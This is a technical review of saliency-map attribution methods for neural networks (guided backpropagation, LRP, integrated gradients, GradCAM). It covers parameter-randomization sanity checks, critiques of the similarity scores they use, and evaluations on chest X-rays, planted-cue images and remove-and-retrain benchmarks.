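Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with such a top layer. Take one patch y, the pixels under the filters at one position. The unit of filter wᵢ is on if wᵢ·y > 0, and Vᵢ is the weight that connects this unit to the class score. The signal that returns to the patch is

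Σᵢ h(Vᵢ) · 1[wᵢ·y > 0] · wᵢ

where h(V) = V for the gradient and h(V) = max(V, 0) for guided backpropagation. Every filter left in this sum has a positive product with the patch. Guided backpropagation combines them with positive multipliers only, so the result must have a positive product with the patch as well. The gradient also uses negative multipliers, which turn filters around, and its sum can point anywhere.

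For example, a patch of two pixels, (3, 1), passes through eight filters of length 1, spaced 45 degrees apart. It turns on four units, those with filters (0.71, −0.71), (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The two rows below use opposite top weights, as for two classes the network treats in opposite ways.

| Top weights of the four units | Gradient | Angle to the patch | Guided backpropagation | Angle to the patch |
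|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | (0.41, −1) | 86° | (1.41, 0) | 18° |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | (−0.41, 1) | 94° | (1, 1) | 27° |

The gradient reverses from one class to the other. Guided backpropagation returns something close to the patch for both.

With many random filters the likeness becomes exact. Suppose that all weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. The average of max(V, 0) is then c/√(2π). The average of the filters whose units are on is

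E[1[w·y > 0] · w] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

because any sideways part of a filter is as likely to point one way as the other, and only the part along y remains. The product of the two averages is c²/(2π) times y/‖y‖, the patch at a standard length. Put together, the patches give the image, whichever class one asks about. For the gradient, the average of V is 0, so the product is 0 as well and only random fluctuations remain.

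Besides random weights, the proof requires many small filters and patches of about the same length ‖y‖, since each patch comes back at the same strength however bright it was. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives the whole image, would need far more. They tried one with 70,000 hidden units on a reduced-size photograph of a cat, and its guided backpropagation map was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

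Deconvolution traces the image only if the network also has max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Deconvolution ignores whether a unit was on, so without pooling it averages over all filters. That average is zero, which leaves only noise, as Nie and colleagues also saw in a random three-layer network. When they added max-pooling, the cat appeared. Max-pooling sends the signal back only to the unit with the largest value in its window. That unit was usually on, so pooling roughly restores the condition that deconvolution ignores.

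Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, relaxed the assumption that the weights follow a normal distribution, requiring only that the weights favour no direction. In their experiments on VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image network, weights drawn from a ring reproduced the image about as well as normally distributed weights. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did markedly worse.

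Trained weights break the assumption, and the map then recovers only part of the image. The first layer of a trained image network consists largely of edge filters, so patches without edges tend to drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 from the bottom up and left the rest random. The map lost more background with each trained convolutional layer, but loading the trained fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference. When they randomized only the first layer of a trained network, the map became blurry. This agrees with the later erratum of Adebayo and colleagues. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers changed.

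Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This is right for their random networks but slightly too strong for trained ones, where the map depends on which patches the learned filters let through. Their comparison shows this, because a simple edge detector kept background that guided backpropagation removed. The map still lacks information about the class. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

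### Rules that forget the upper layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of the layer below, then repeats the division down to the pixels, without following derivatives. In a popular variant, the z⁺ rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contributed 6, 2 and −3, they get 6/8, 2/8 and none of the relevance. Two related methods, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, use the same rule.

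For a whole layer, these shares form a matrix Z⁺ without negative entries. The map is a product of such matrices, applied to a list v that selects the class:

map = Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ … Zₙ⁺ v

Sixt and colleagues proved that products of this kind approach a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. Such a matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, so Cv = c(γ·v). The list v affects only the number γ·v, which stretches or flips the fixed picture c. Programs then remove the stretching when they rescale the map for display.

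The convergence can be quick. Take the same matrix for every layer:

A = [[2, 1], [1, 3]],  A² = [[5, 5], [5, 10]],  A³ = [[15, 20], [20, 35]]

Each inner bracket is a row. The columns of A are (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the cosine of the angle between them is 5/(√5·√10), or about 0.71. The cosine rises to 0.95 for A² and 0.99 for A³. If the top layer selects one class with v = (1, 0) and another with v = (0, 1), the first class's map is the first column and the second class's map is the second column. After one layer the maps are (2, 1) and (1, 3), which rank the two pixels in opposite orders. After three layers they are (15, 20) and (20, 35), which both rank the second pixel higher and look much alike once rescaled.

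The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying the matrix by another non-negative matrix produces sums of these columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the old cone, and the cone narrows from layer to layer. Negative entries can prevent this. The columns of [[1, −1], [1, 1]] are at right angles, and they stay at right angles however many times the matrix is multiplied by itself. The theorem also requires the sequence of matrices to converge to a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. This excludes the identity matrix, which leaves the cone unchanged.

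Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes in practice. For 200 images, they propagated two random relevance vectors down from the top of a network and computed the cosine between them along the way. On a six-layer network, the median cosine for the z⁺ rule differed from 1 by less than a millionth. On VGG-16, they made one map for the Persian cat and another for the King Charles spaniel in the same picture, and the two maps were practically identical. This failure is easy to miss on the usual test images because each shows only one kind of object.

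The plain gradient avoids this convergence because its matrices contain negative weights. So do SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which average gradients, and GradCAM, which relies on the last convolutional layer. Methods that only alter the input and observe the output also avoid it, because they have no backward rule. Among the modified rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT did not converge. It propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. LRP can also avoid convergence if it keeps negative contributions in full, but it then equals gradient times input in networks built from ReLU, linear and max-pooling layers.

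Mixing rules helps only partly. One recipe uses the full LRP rule in the top layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomization changes the resulting maps, but mostly the brightness of each region. The detail within a region stays the same because the convergence begins again where the second rule starts to apply.

Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, as Sixt and colleagues acknowledge. It removes negative signals but keeps negative weights, so the theorem about non-negative matrices does not cover it. Zheng and colleagues propose one explanation for both families, which is that all these rules turn the signal towards the input by filtering out negative terms. They tested this against the rank-one account by deleting most of the top-layer weights instead of randomizing them. The maps lost much of their content, whereas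 full convergence to rank one would have left them unchanged. The experiment shows that the upper layers can still matter in practice. It is weaker evidence against the theorem, because the theorem excludes matrices with columns at right angles, and a matrix of mostly zeros can have such columns when they share no non-zero entries.

### Multiplying the picture back in

Gradient times input has neither problem, but its maps also show the image, because multiplying the gradient by the image keeps the image visible even when the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the gradients with random vectors.

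Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, had found another consequence of the multiplication a year earlier. Add a constant list m to every input, and subtract w·m from the bias of each first-layer unit with weights w. Then

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

so every unit computes what it did before. With w = (2, −1), x = (1, 3) and no bias, the output is 2 − 3 = −1. Shift both inputs by 1, and the bias becomes −1. The output is 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 again, and the gradient is still (2, −1). But gradient times input goes from (2, −3) to (4, −4).

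Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks on MNIST. One received pixels from 0 to 1, and the other received the same pixels shifted to run from −1 to 0, with its biases adjusted to match. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly, and their gradients were identical, but gradient times input gave different maps for the two networks. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also gave different maps, because zero stands for black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the method compared each digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other.

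The reply is that a method with a reference point needs that point shifted too. In the small example, a baseline of (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), and integrated gradients gives ((2 − 1)·2, (4 − 1)·(−1)) = (2, −3), as before. This holds for any network and any constant shift, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′ and the gradients along the two paths match point by point. Kindermans and colleagues report that the attributions also stay the same when the baseline is set to the darkest value in the shifted data. They then made the method fail by adding a checkerboard to every image. The pattern appeared in the maps because the evenly black baseline did not contain it, and adding the checkerboard to the baseline too would have removed it.

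The example therefore does not refute integrated gradients, but it puts the burden on the user, who has to know how someone prepared the data and what "nothing to see" means in that encoding. Gradient times input offers no reference point to adjust. Kindermans and colleagues exploited this by choosing a map ŝ first and solving for the shift that produces it:

m = ŝ / (∂S/∂x) − x

Adding this shift m to the input x and multiplying the result by the gradient gives the chosen saliency map ŝ. They used a drawing of a cat for ŝ and limited the shift so that the handwritten digit stayed visible. The saliency map for the digit then showed the cat.

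Guided backpropagation passes this test because it uses the pixel values only to determine which units are on, and the shift does not change which ones are. But its maps barely change with the class, a flaw that a user who checked only for this invariance would have missed.

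## Objections to the randomization test and its revised versions

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld, 2021) reported that guided backpropagation, which failed the parameter randomization test in 2018, passes it on suitably designed images. Other critics found faults in the scores used to compare maps and in the practice of randomizing a network from the top down.

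### When both networks ought to give the same map

The digit is the only content in an MNIST image, so the outputs of a trained network and a random network both depend on it. A faithful method may therefore highlight the digit for both networks, and similar maps would not show that the method ignores the weights. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

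They describe the problem as confounding, in which a common cause obscures the effect of one thing on another. In their causal graph, the task (the images together with their labels) determines what the trained network learns and also which images the tester uses. The network and the image together then determine the map. Besides the direct route from network to map, there is thus an indirect one, from the network back to the task, on to the image and from there to the map. To allow for this, Yona and Greenfeld compare the maps task by task:

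effect of training on the map of image x = Σₜ (E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)) · P(t | x)

E(x; Mₜ) is the map for a network trained on task t, E(x; M′) is the map for a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t.

The causal argument goes slightly further than the graph supports. Adebayo and colleagues compared two networks on the same image, which already blocks the indirect route through the image. The remaining problem is generalization, because the two maps may be alike on one task and differ on another, and the 2018 tests used only ordinary tasks.

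For their first new task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of an MNIST digit with probability ½ and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. For an intact digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, an intact digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the new one with probability 1/3, because only half of the new task's digits are intact. The difference between the trained and random networks' maps is close to zero for the ordinary task but not for the new one, so the sum weighted by these probabilities is not zero.

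Two further experiments used images where it was known which part a network had to use. Each image showed a digit with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network was trained to name the addition and another to name the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and in both cases they differed from the map of a random network.

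The last experiment used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label always named the object from the first group. An ImageNet network reached about 77% accuracy after further training on these pairs. For an espresso beside a baboon, for example, the trained network's guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from the ImageNet network before the further training highlighted both pictures.

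The study is a small workshop paper that compares only two methods, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, and judges the maps by eye, without a similarity score. Its criterion is easy to meet, since a clear difference on one task is usually enough to make the sum non-zero. Guided backpropagation could meet it through the lower layers alone, because a network trained to ignore baboons may learn filters that let less of the baboon through. The experiments refute the claim that the map is independent of the model, but they do not show that the map explains the choice between classes. Yona and Greenfeld keep the principle that a map must depend on the model, and worry that the test may be "too weak" to separate existing methods.

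### How noise improves a similarity score

Some measurement errors make two maps look more alike than they are. Sundararajan and Taly had already traced the high correlations for integrated gradients to missing signs and to pixels that were zero in both maps. In a simulation, the rank correlation between two lists of 784 random positive numbers, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, exceeded 0.8 once half of the positions were zero in both lists.

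Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two tests that rank attribution methods differently. In the first, they blurred the 30 patches with the highest attributions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one after another, and measured how far the network's output for the class fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the second, the randomization test, guided backpropagation did worse than all three.

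The conflict does not show which test is at fault. Binder and colleagues concede that blurring makes an image partly implausible. A map that merely traces the object might also do well, because blurring the object usually lowers the network's score, and their comparison did not include an edge detector. Five of them had helped introduce LRP, one of the criticized methods. But their main objection to the similarity scores is mathematical and does not depend on the blurring experiment.

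SSIM compares two maps A and B window by window:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average value in the window, σ² is the variance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The covariance σ_AB is positive when both maps tend to be bright in the same places. Independent noise increases the variances in the second factor but leaves the covariance unchanged, so the score falls.

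If both maps have the same average, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and the constants are negligible, SSIM is 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If each map also contains independent noise with a variance of 3, SSIM falls to 2 × 0.5 / (4 + 4) = 0.125. A method that produces the noisier maps therefore appears far more sensitive to the weights than one that produces the noise-free maps, although the two differ only in noise.

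Binder and colleagues proved that, among pairs of maps with non-negative covariance, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM. A program that ignored the network and generated new random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent score on the test. They proved corresponding results for Spearman's rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between rescaled maps. That difference is 2 for two unrelated maps that average zero, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value.

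The same network and image always give the same gradient map, whereas this program's output is random. But the gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. Such a map depends on the weights, as the test requires, but much of what changes when the weights are randomized may carry little information about the prediction.

### What top-down randomization leaves in place

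Binder and colleagues also objected to the order of the cascade. After the first few steps, the network still consists of a trained lower part φ and a random upper part g:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

If the lower layers φ do not respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever the upper layers g compute. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel an attribution near zero before and after g is randomized. When VGG-16 was randomized from layer 12 upwards, the LRP maps still showed a lake surface and a patch of grass as irrelevant, and the outline of a fish remained visible.

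Strong signals from the lower part also tend to remain strong. Suppose that a random unit receives ten inputs of size 5 and ten of size 1, each multiplied by a random weight from the same normal distribution with mean zero. If the ten large inputs contribute a positive amount in total, the ten small ones match or exceed it with a probability of only

½ − arctan(5)/π ≈ 0.06

With forty small inputs, the probability is still only about 0.12. The theorem behind this calculation covers a single unit, but Binder and colleagues observed the same tendency in whole networks, where regions with strong activations continued to dominate the map.

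Residual networks, or ResNets, preserve even more because they have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Because the network had changed only in part, a map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

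Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested how much the order of layer randomization matters. They randomized VGG-16 and an 18-layer ResNet once from the top and once from the bottom. In both orders, the first step reduced accuracy to about 0.001, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. But the maps changed more when randomization began at the bottom, including those from guided backpropagation and from LRP with the z⁺ rule, which had hardly changed under randomization from the top.

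This result supports guided backpropagation less than it seems to. Starting the randomization at the bottom layer removes the trained filters that the method's map depends on, so the map has to change whether or not it also depends on the upper layers. To test whether a map explains the choice of class, researchers still have to change the upper layers, and then allow for the fact that the unchanged lower layers keep the maps similar.

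### The smoothed and the efficient test

Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised tests, first presented in their workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The first, Smooth MPRT (for Model Parameter Randomisation Test), reduces noise by averaging maps before comparing them. It adds small random disturbances to the image 50 times, averages the 50 resulting maps from the trained network, does the same for the randomized network, and compares the two averages. In the SSIM example above, averaging 50 independent samples would reduce the noise variance from 3 to 0.06 and bring the score from 0.125 back to about 0.47.

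As expected, smoothing made gradient-based maps much more similar before and after randomization and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on the ResNet, so the noise that smoothing removes accounts for only about a tenth of that difference. The smoothed test is also slow, and it makes the gradient harder to distinguish from SmoothGrad, which is itself an average over noisy copies of the input.

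The second version, Efficient MPRT, does without a direct comparison of the two maps. It sorts the attributions in each map into 100 bins by value and calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the bins:

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,  score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

where pᵢ is the share of attributions in bin i. Suppose that a map of eight pixels has six values in one bin and two in another. Its entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is 0.81. If full randomization spreads the values evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 2 and the score is (2 − 0.81)/0.81, or about 1.47. Hedström and colleagues expect such a rise from a faithful method, because the predictions of a random network are less certain.

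Comparing entropy before and after randomization avoids the dependence on layer order and on the choice of similarity score, but entropy ignores where the pixels are. If randomization swapped every bright pixel on a bird with a dark one in the sky, the score would be zero. The test also assumes that a random network's map should be more disordered, not merely different.

Efficient MPRT ranks guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original test's order in 2018. No method did best on all the datasets and networks. Hedström and colleagues included purely random attributions as a lower bound. The new test scored these lower than the original test did, but in some settings it scored LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad slightly lower than the random attributions.

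*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) provides a procedure for checking the tests themselves. It disturbs the images or the network's weights and checks whether a test's results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. A perfectly reliable test would score 1, but none scored above 0.74. In each of 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods, one of the two revised tests scored highest, though often by less than a standard deviation. Each revised test also scored below the original in four combinations. The revisions are therefore modest improvements, and neither can replace the other.

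Hedström and colleagues note that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods pass if any change counts. Binder and colleagues had recommended this use, writing that the similarity score "should only be used as a binary test". This avoids unfair rankings, but it removes most of the test's power to reject a method unless someone sets a threshold for how much change is enough.

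### Language models and object detectors

The outcome also varies with the type of model. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Narine Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Facebook AI calculated integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by x − x′. On an Inception image network, the map without this factor looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and its SSIM was about half that of the map with it. They therefore advise users to compare the two maps before trusting the outline they see.

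They repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. This time both versions changed, with a median cosine similarity near zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, which has no visible outline, and the program adds up the attributions for these numbers into a single value for the word. Positive and negative attributions can cancel in the sum, so the multiplication leaves little trace in that value.

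Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images, but part of this difference comes from their use of SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Their appendix also reports rank correlations, and the median is close to zero for both images and text.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the test to networks that draw a box around each object and name its class. They applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each to three detectors, using 15 photographs, and scored the changes by eye on six criteria. All four methods got the maximum 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation got 1 point and both versions of integrated gradients got 5.

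The architecture explains some of these differences. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and behaves like the plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided backpropagation maps, which raised their SSIM. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. This conclusion is tentative because they used 15 images and criteria they devised themselves. They also report the outcome inconsistently. In the results section they pass every method because each map changed somewhat, but in the captions they state that Faster R-CNN fails.

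### Recent use of the test

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the test, with different scores and different amounts of randomization. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomizing the classification layer reduced the rank correlation more steeply than the Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the published shortcomings and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. However, it randomizes only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, and the objection about leaving the lower part of the network intact applies most directly to this kind of randomization.

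*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports the result after full randomization and omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. It still uses the rank correlation of absolute values. But the proof that noise improves the score also applies to rank correlation, and Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that taking absolute values can hide changes in sign.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on an image network that produces its own explanation map, gives the clearest recent example of a misleading score. After full randomization, the rank correlation between the old and new maps' patches was negative, and the top tenth of the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. But their cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own looks like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values, because the brightness they share outweighs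 their differences. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank three pixels in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 361/365, or 0.989.

### Which conclusions of 2018 survive

Failing the randomization test is informative if the tester randomized the layers relevant to the question, checked that this changed the network's output, and used images on which a faithful map should differ between the trained and the random network. The similarity score must also keep signs where they are meaningful, exclude pixels that are zero by construction, and be reported with a reference value for unrelated maps. The high correlations for integrated gradients on MNIST do not meet these conditions, so they are not evidence that its attribution values are independent of the weights, though the warning about its greyscale pictures still applies.

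The best evidence about guided backpropagation now comes from keeping the trained network, instead of randomizing it, and checking whether the map changes when the predicted class does. Nie and colleagues did this with an altered image of a panda. Their result supports the conclusion that guided backpropagation is a poor guide to why a network chose one class over another, which is narrower than the conclusion drawn from the randomization test in 2018.

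Passing a randomization test shows little, since even random numbers can pass with an excellent score. Sarpong and Commey also warn that a method can pass both randomization tests and still be uninformative in practice. The gradient's good results in 2018 are therefore weak evidence in its favour, and the size of its lead over other methods does not measure faithfulness.

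## Whether saliency maps help to find model errors and read medical images

A saliency map can depend on every learned weight and still not help the person who looks at it. Radiologists want maps to show where a disease is, and developers want them to reveal when a network relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Several groups have tested these uses directly, and the maps have mostly done badly.

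### Chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) evaluated eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one for pneumonia. Their classifiers learned only whether the disease was present. The group then measured how well the maps matched the collections' outlines of each pneumothorax and boxes around each pneumonia.

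To compute the score, researchers mark the pixels of a map that are brighter than a threshold and lower the threshold step by step. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that the marked pixels cover. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is 1 for a perfect map. For a random map, it is about the share of the image that the disease covers, which can be very small.

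Arun and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of networks trained directly on the outlines or boxes. They also compared the maps with a much cruder reference, the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
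| Average outline or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image, was the only method that did significantly better than the average picture. That picture contains nothing about the patient or the classifier, so a map can get a fair localization score without being faithful. XRAI's own maps are suspect because they still resembled the original maps after Arun and colleagues randomized the whole classifier. The resemblance was at least as strong as that between the maps of two different patients. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the randomization test.

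A poor localization score is ambiguous too. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, and a classifier may learn to rely on the tube, much of which can lie outside the outlined pneumothorax. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and score badly, even though it would show the developer the problem with the model.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings, and a separate group outlined the same X-rays to provide a human score. The comparison used two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so two outlines of 100 pixels that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. Hit rate is how often the map's brightest pixel lies inside the reference outline.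 The researchers acknowledge that when a map misses the disease, they cannot tell whether the classifier or the map is at fault.

GradCAM generally did best, but on average its overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate almost 30% lower. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Its grid here has only 14 by 14 cells, stretched over an image usually 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across. The classifier for support devices was among the most accurate of the ten, but GradCAM's brightest pixel hit the device in only 36% of cases. GradCAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material).

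Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier twice and used SSIM to measure how similar the two maps of each X-ray were. For pneumothorax, the similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, whereas two separately trained localization networks reached 0.976. A hospital that retrained its classifier could therefore get quite different maps even if the accuracy stayed the same.

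Such a change can occur even when the maps are faithful. If two pixels always have the same value, one network may rely on the first and another on the second with equal accuracy, so faithful maps of the two networks must differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows more generally that no ranking of strongly related features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

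A saliency map is harder to defend when it stays the same while the model's predictions get worse. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype became 8.6% worse, on the usual measure, at separating sick from healthy patients, but its saliency map did not change. When experts tried to tell which images had been altered, they were right less than 44.8% of the time.

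Evaluations on other kinds of scans have also been unfavourable. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) draws that conclusion from X-rays of the arm and shoulder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 GradCAM maps of three-dimensional scans and found that 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion and none pointed to the lesion's core. However, only one person judged these maps, and the paper promotes a rival method.

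*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports a more ambiguous result for glaucoma, an eye disease. In the paper's own images of eyes with glaucoma, the maps highlighted the parts of the optic disc that doctors also consider important. This agreement disappeared on images from elsewhere, but the networks were also less accurate on those images, so the maps may have reflected a real change in what the networks relied on.

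None of these scores measures whether a doctor makes better decisions with a map. Arun and colleagues cite a 2019 study of diabetic eye disease by Rory Sayres and colleagues, in which showing doctors a map along with the model's prediction did not improve their performance more than showing the prediction alone. They also cite a survey in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, so specialists' approval is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

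### Images with a planted cue

Nobody knows what a classifier relied on in a real X-ray, so Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built artificial images in which they could control this. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels with a black background and may contain a white letter A or B, a large box and a small box in random places. Under a simple rule, the label depends on one object. For example, it is 1 whenever there is a large box. Under a complex rule, the label depends on several objects. For example, it is 1 only if both boxes are present, whatever the letter.

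Kim and colleagues trained a network on labelled images with different combinations of objects, then compared its answers on new images that differed in a single object. If adding an object, such as a letter, never changes the answer, the network does not use that object, and a faithful map should not highlight it. They counted a map as successful if more than half of its total attribution fell on the objects that affected the answer.

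With simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, including integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. The black background probably explains part of the difference. As on MNIST, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels no attribution, so all of it falls on the objects. The four methods that failed do not multiply by the input, so they lack this advantage. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell far short of the threshold in its worst cases, even with simple rules.

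All the methods did worse with complex rules. Under the five complex rules, only one method, a variant of LRP, succeeded on every type of image tested, and it did so under just one rule. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods overall, highlighted practically every object under every rule. In some images, the large box looked like the most important object even though the network ignored it.

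A user who already suspects that the network relies on the large box can check whether the saliency map marks it, but the map may mark a box that has no effect on the network's output. Without such a suspicion, the user sees several bright objects and cannot tell which rule the network follows. Kim and colleagues point out that users usually have no prior suspicion, since they turn to saliency maps to find out what the network relies on.

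Integrated gradients can fail in this way even when its attributions are correct by its own definition. Suppose a network's answer depends on the letter only when there is no small box. Early on the path from a black image to the full one, the small box may be too faint for the network to detect, so the method can attribute part of the answer to the letter even though the letter has no effect on the final answer. This misleads someone who wants to know what the answer for this image depends on.

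Earlier tests with known cues were easier. In 2020, Adebayo and other colleagues placed an object from one photograph on the background of another, so that a network could rely on the background alone. Kim and colleagues report that their results for simple rules roughly agree with that work, but that most methods that did well on those rules did much worse when the rule involved several objects.

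### Deleting the pixels with the highest attributions

Ordinary photographs have no planted rule against which to check a map, but researchers can delete the pixels it marks and measure how much accuracy falls. Sundararajan and colleagues had rejected such tests because a damaged photograph looks unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones, but a new network trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, and the first network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

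In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), Hooker and colleagues use the method under test to score the pixels of every training and test image. They then replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels and train five networks from scratch at each level. The faster accuracy falls, the better the method is at finding informative pixels. Random deletion and an edge detector serve as controls.

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random deletion on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the maps before averaging them, did far better than random deletion.

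Retraining takes a lot of computation, so later papers often used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels selected by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. GradCAM did well in that paper and in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). The 2019 paper also notes that integrated gradients performs poorly on ROAR even though it satisfies its axioms.

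GradCAM may owe some of its success to the blurriness of its maps. In the 2021 paper, smoothing the maps of the paper's own proposed method raised that method's score to about GradCAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a map marks every second pixel of a bird's wing for deletion, a retrained network can fill the gaps from the remaining pixels, but it cannot if the map marks the whole wing.

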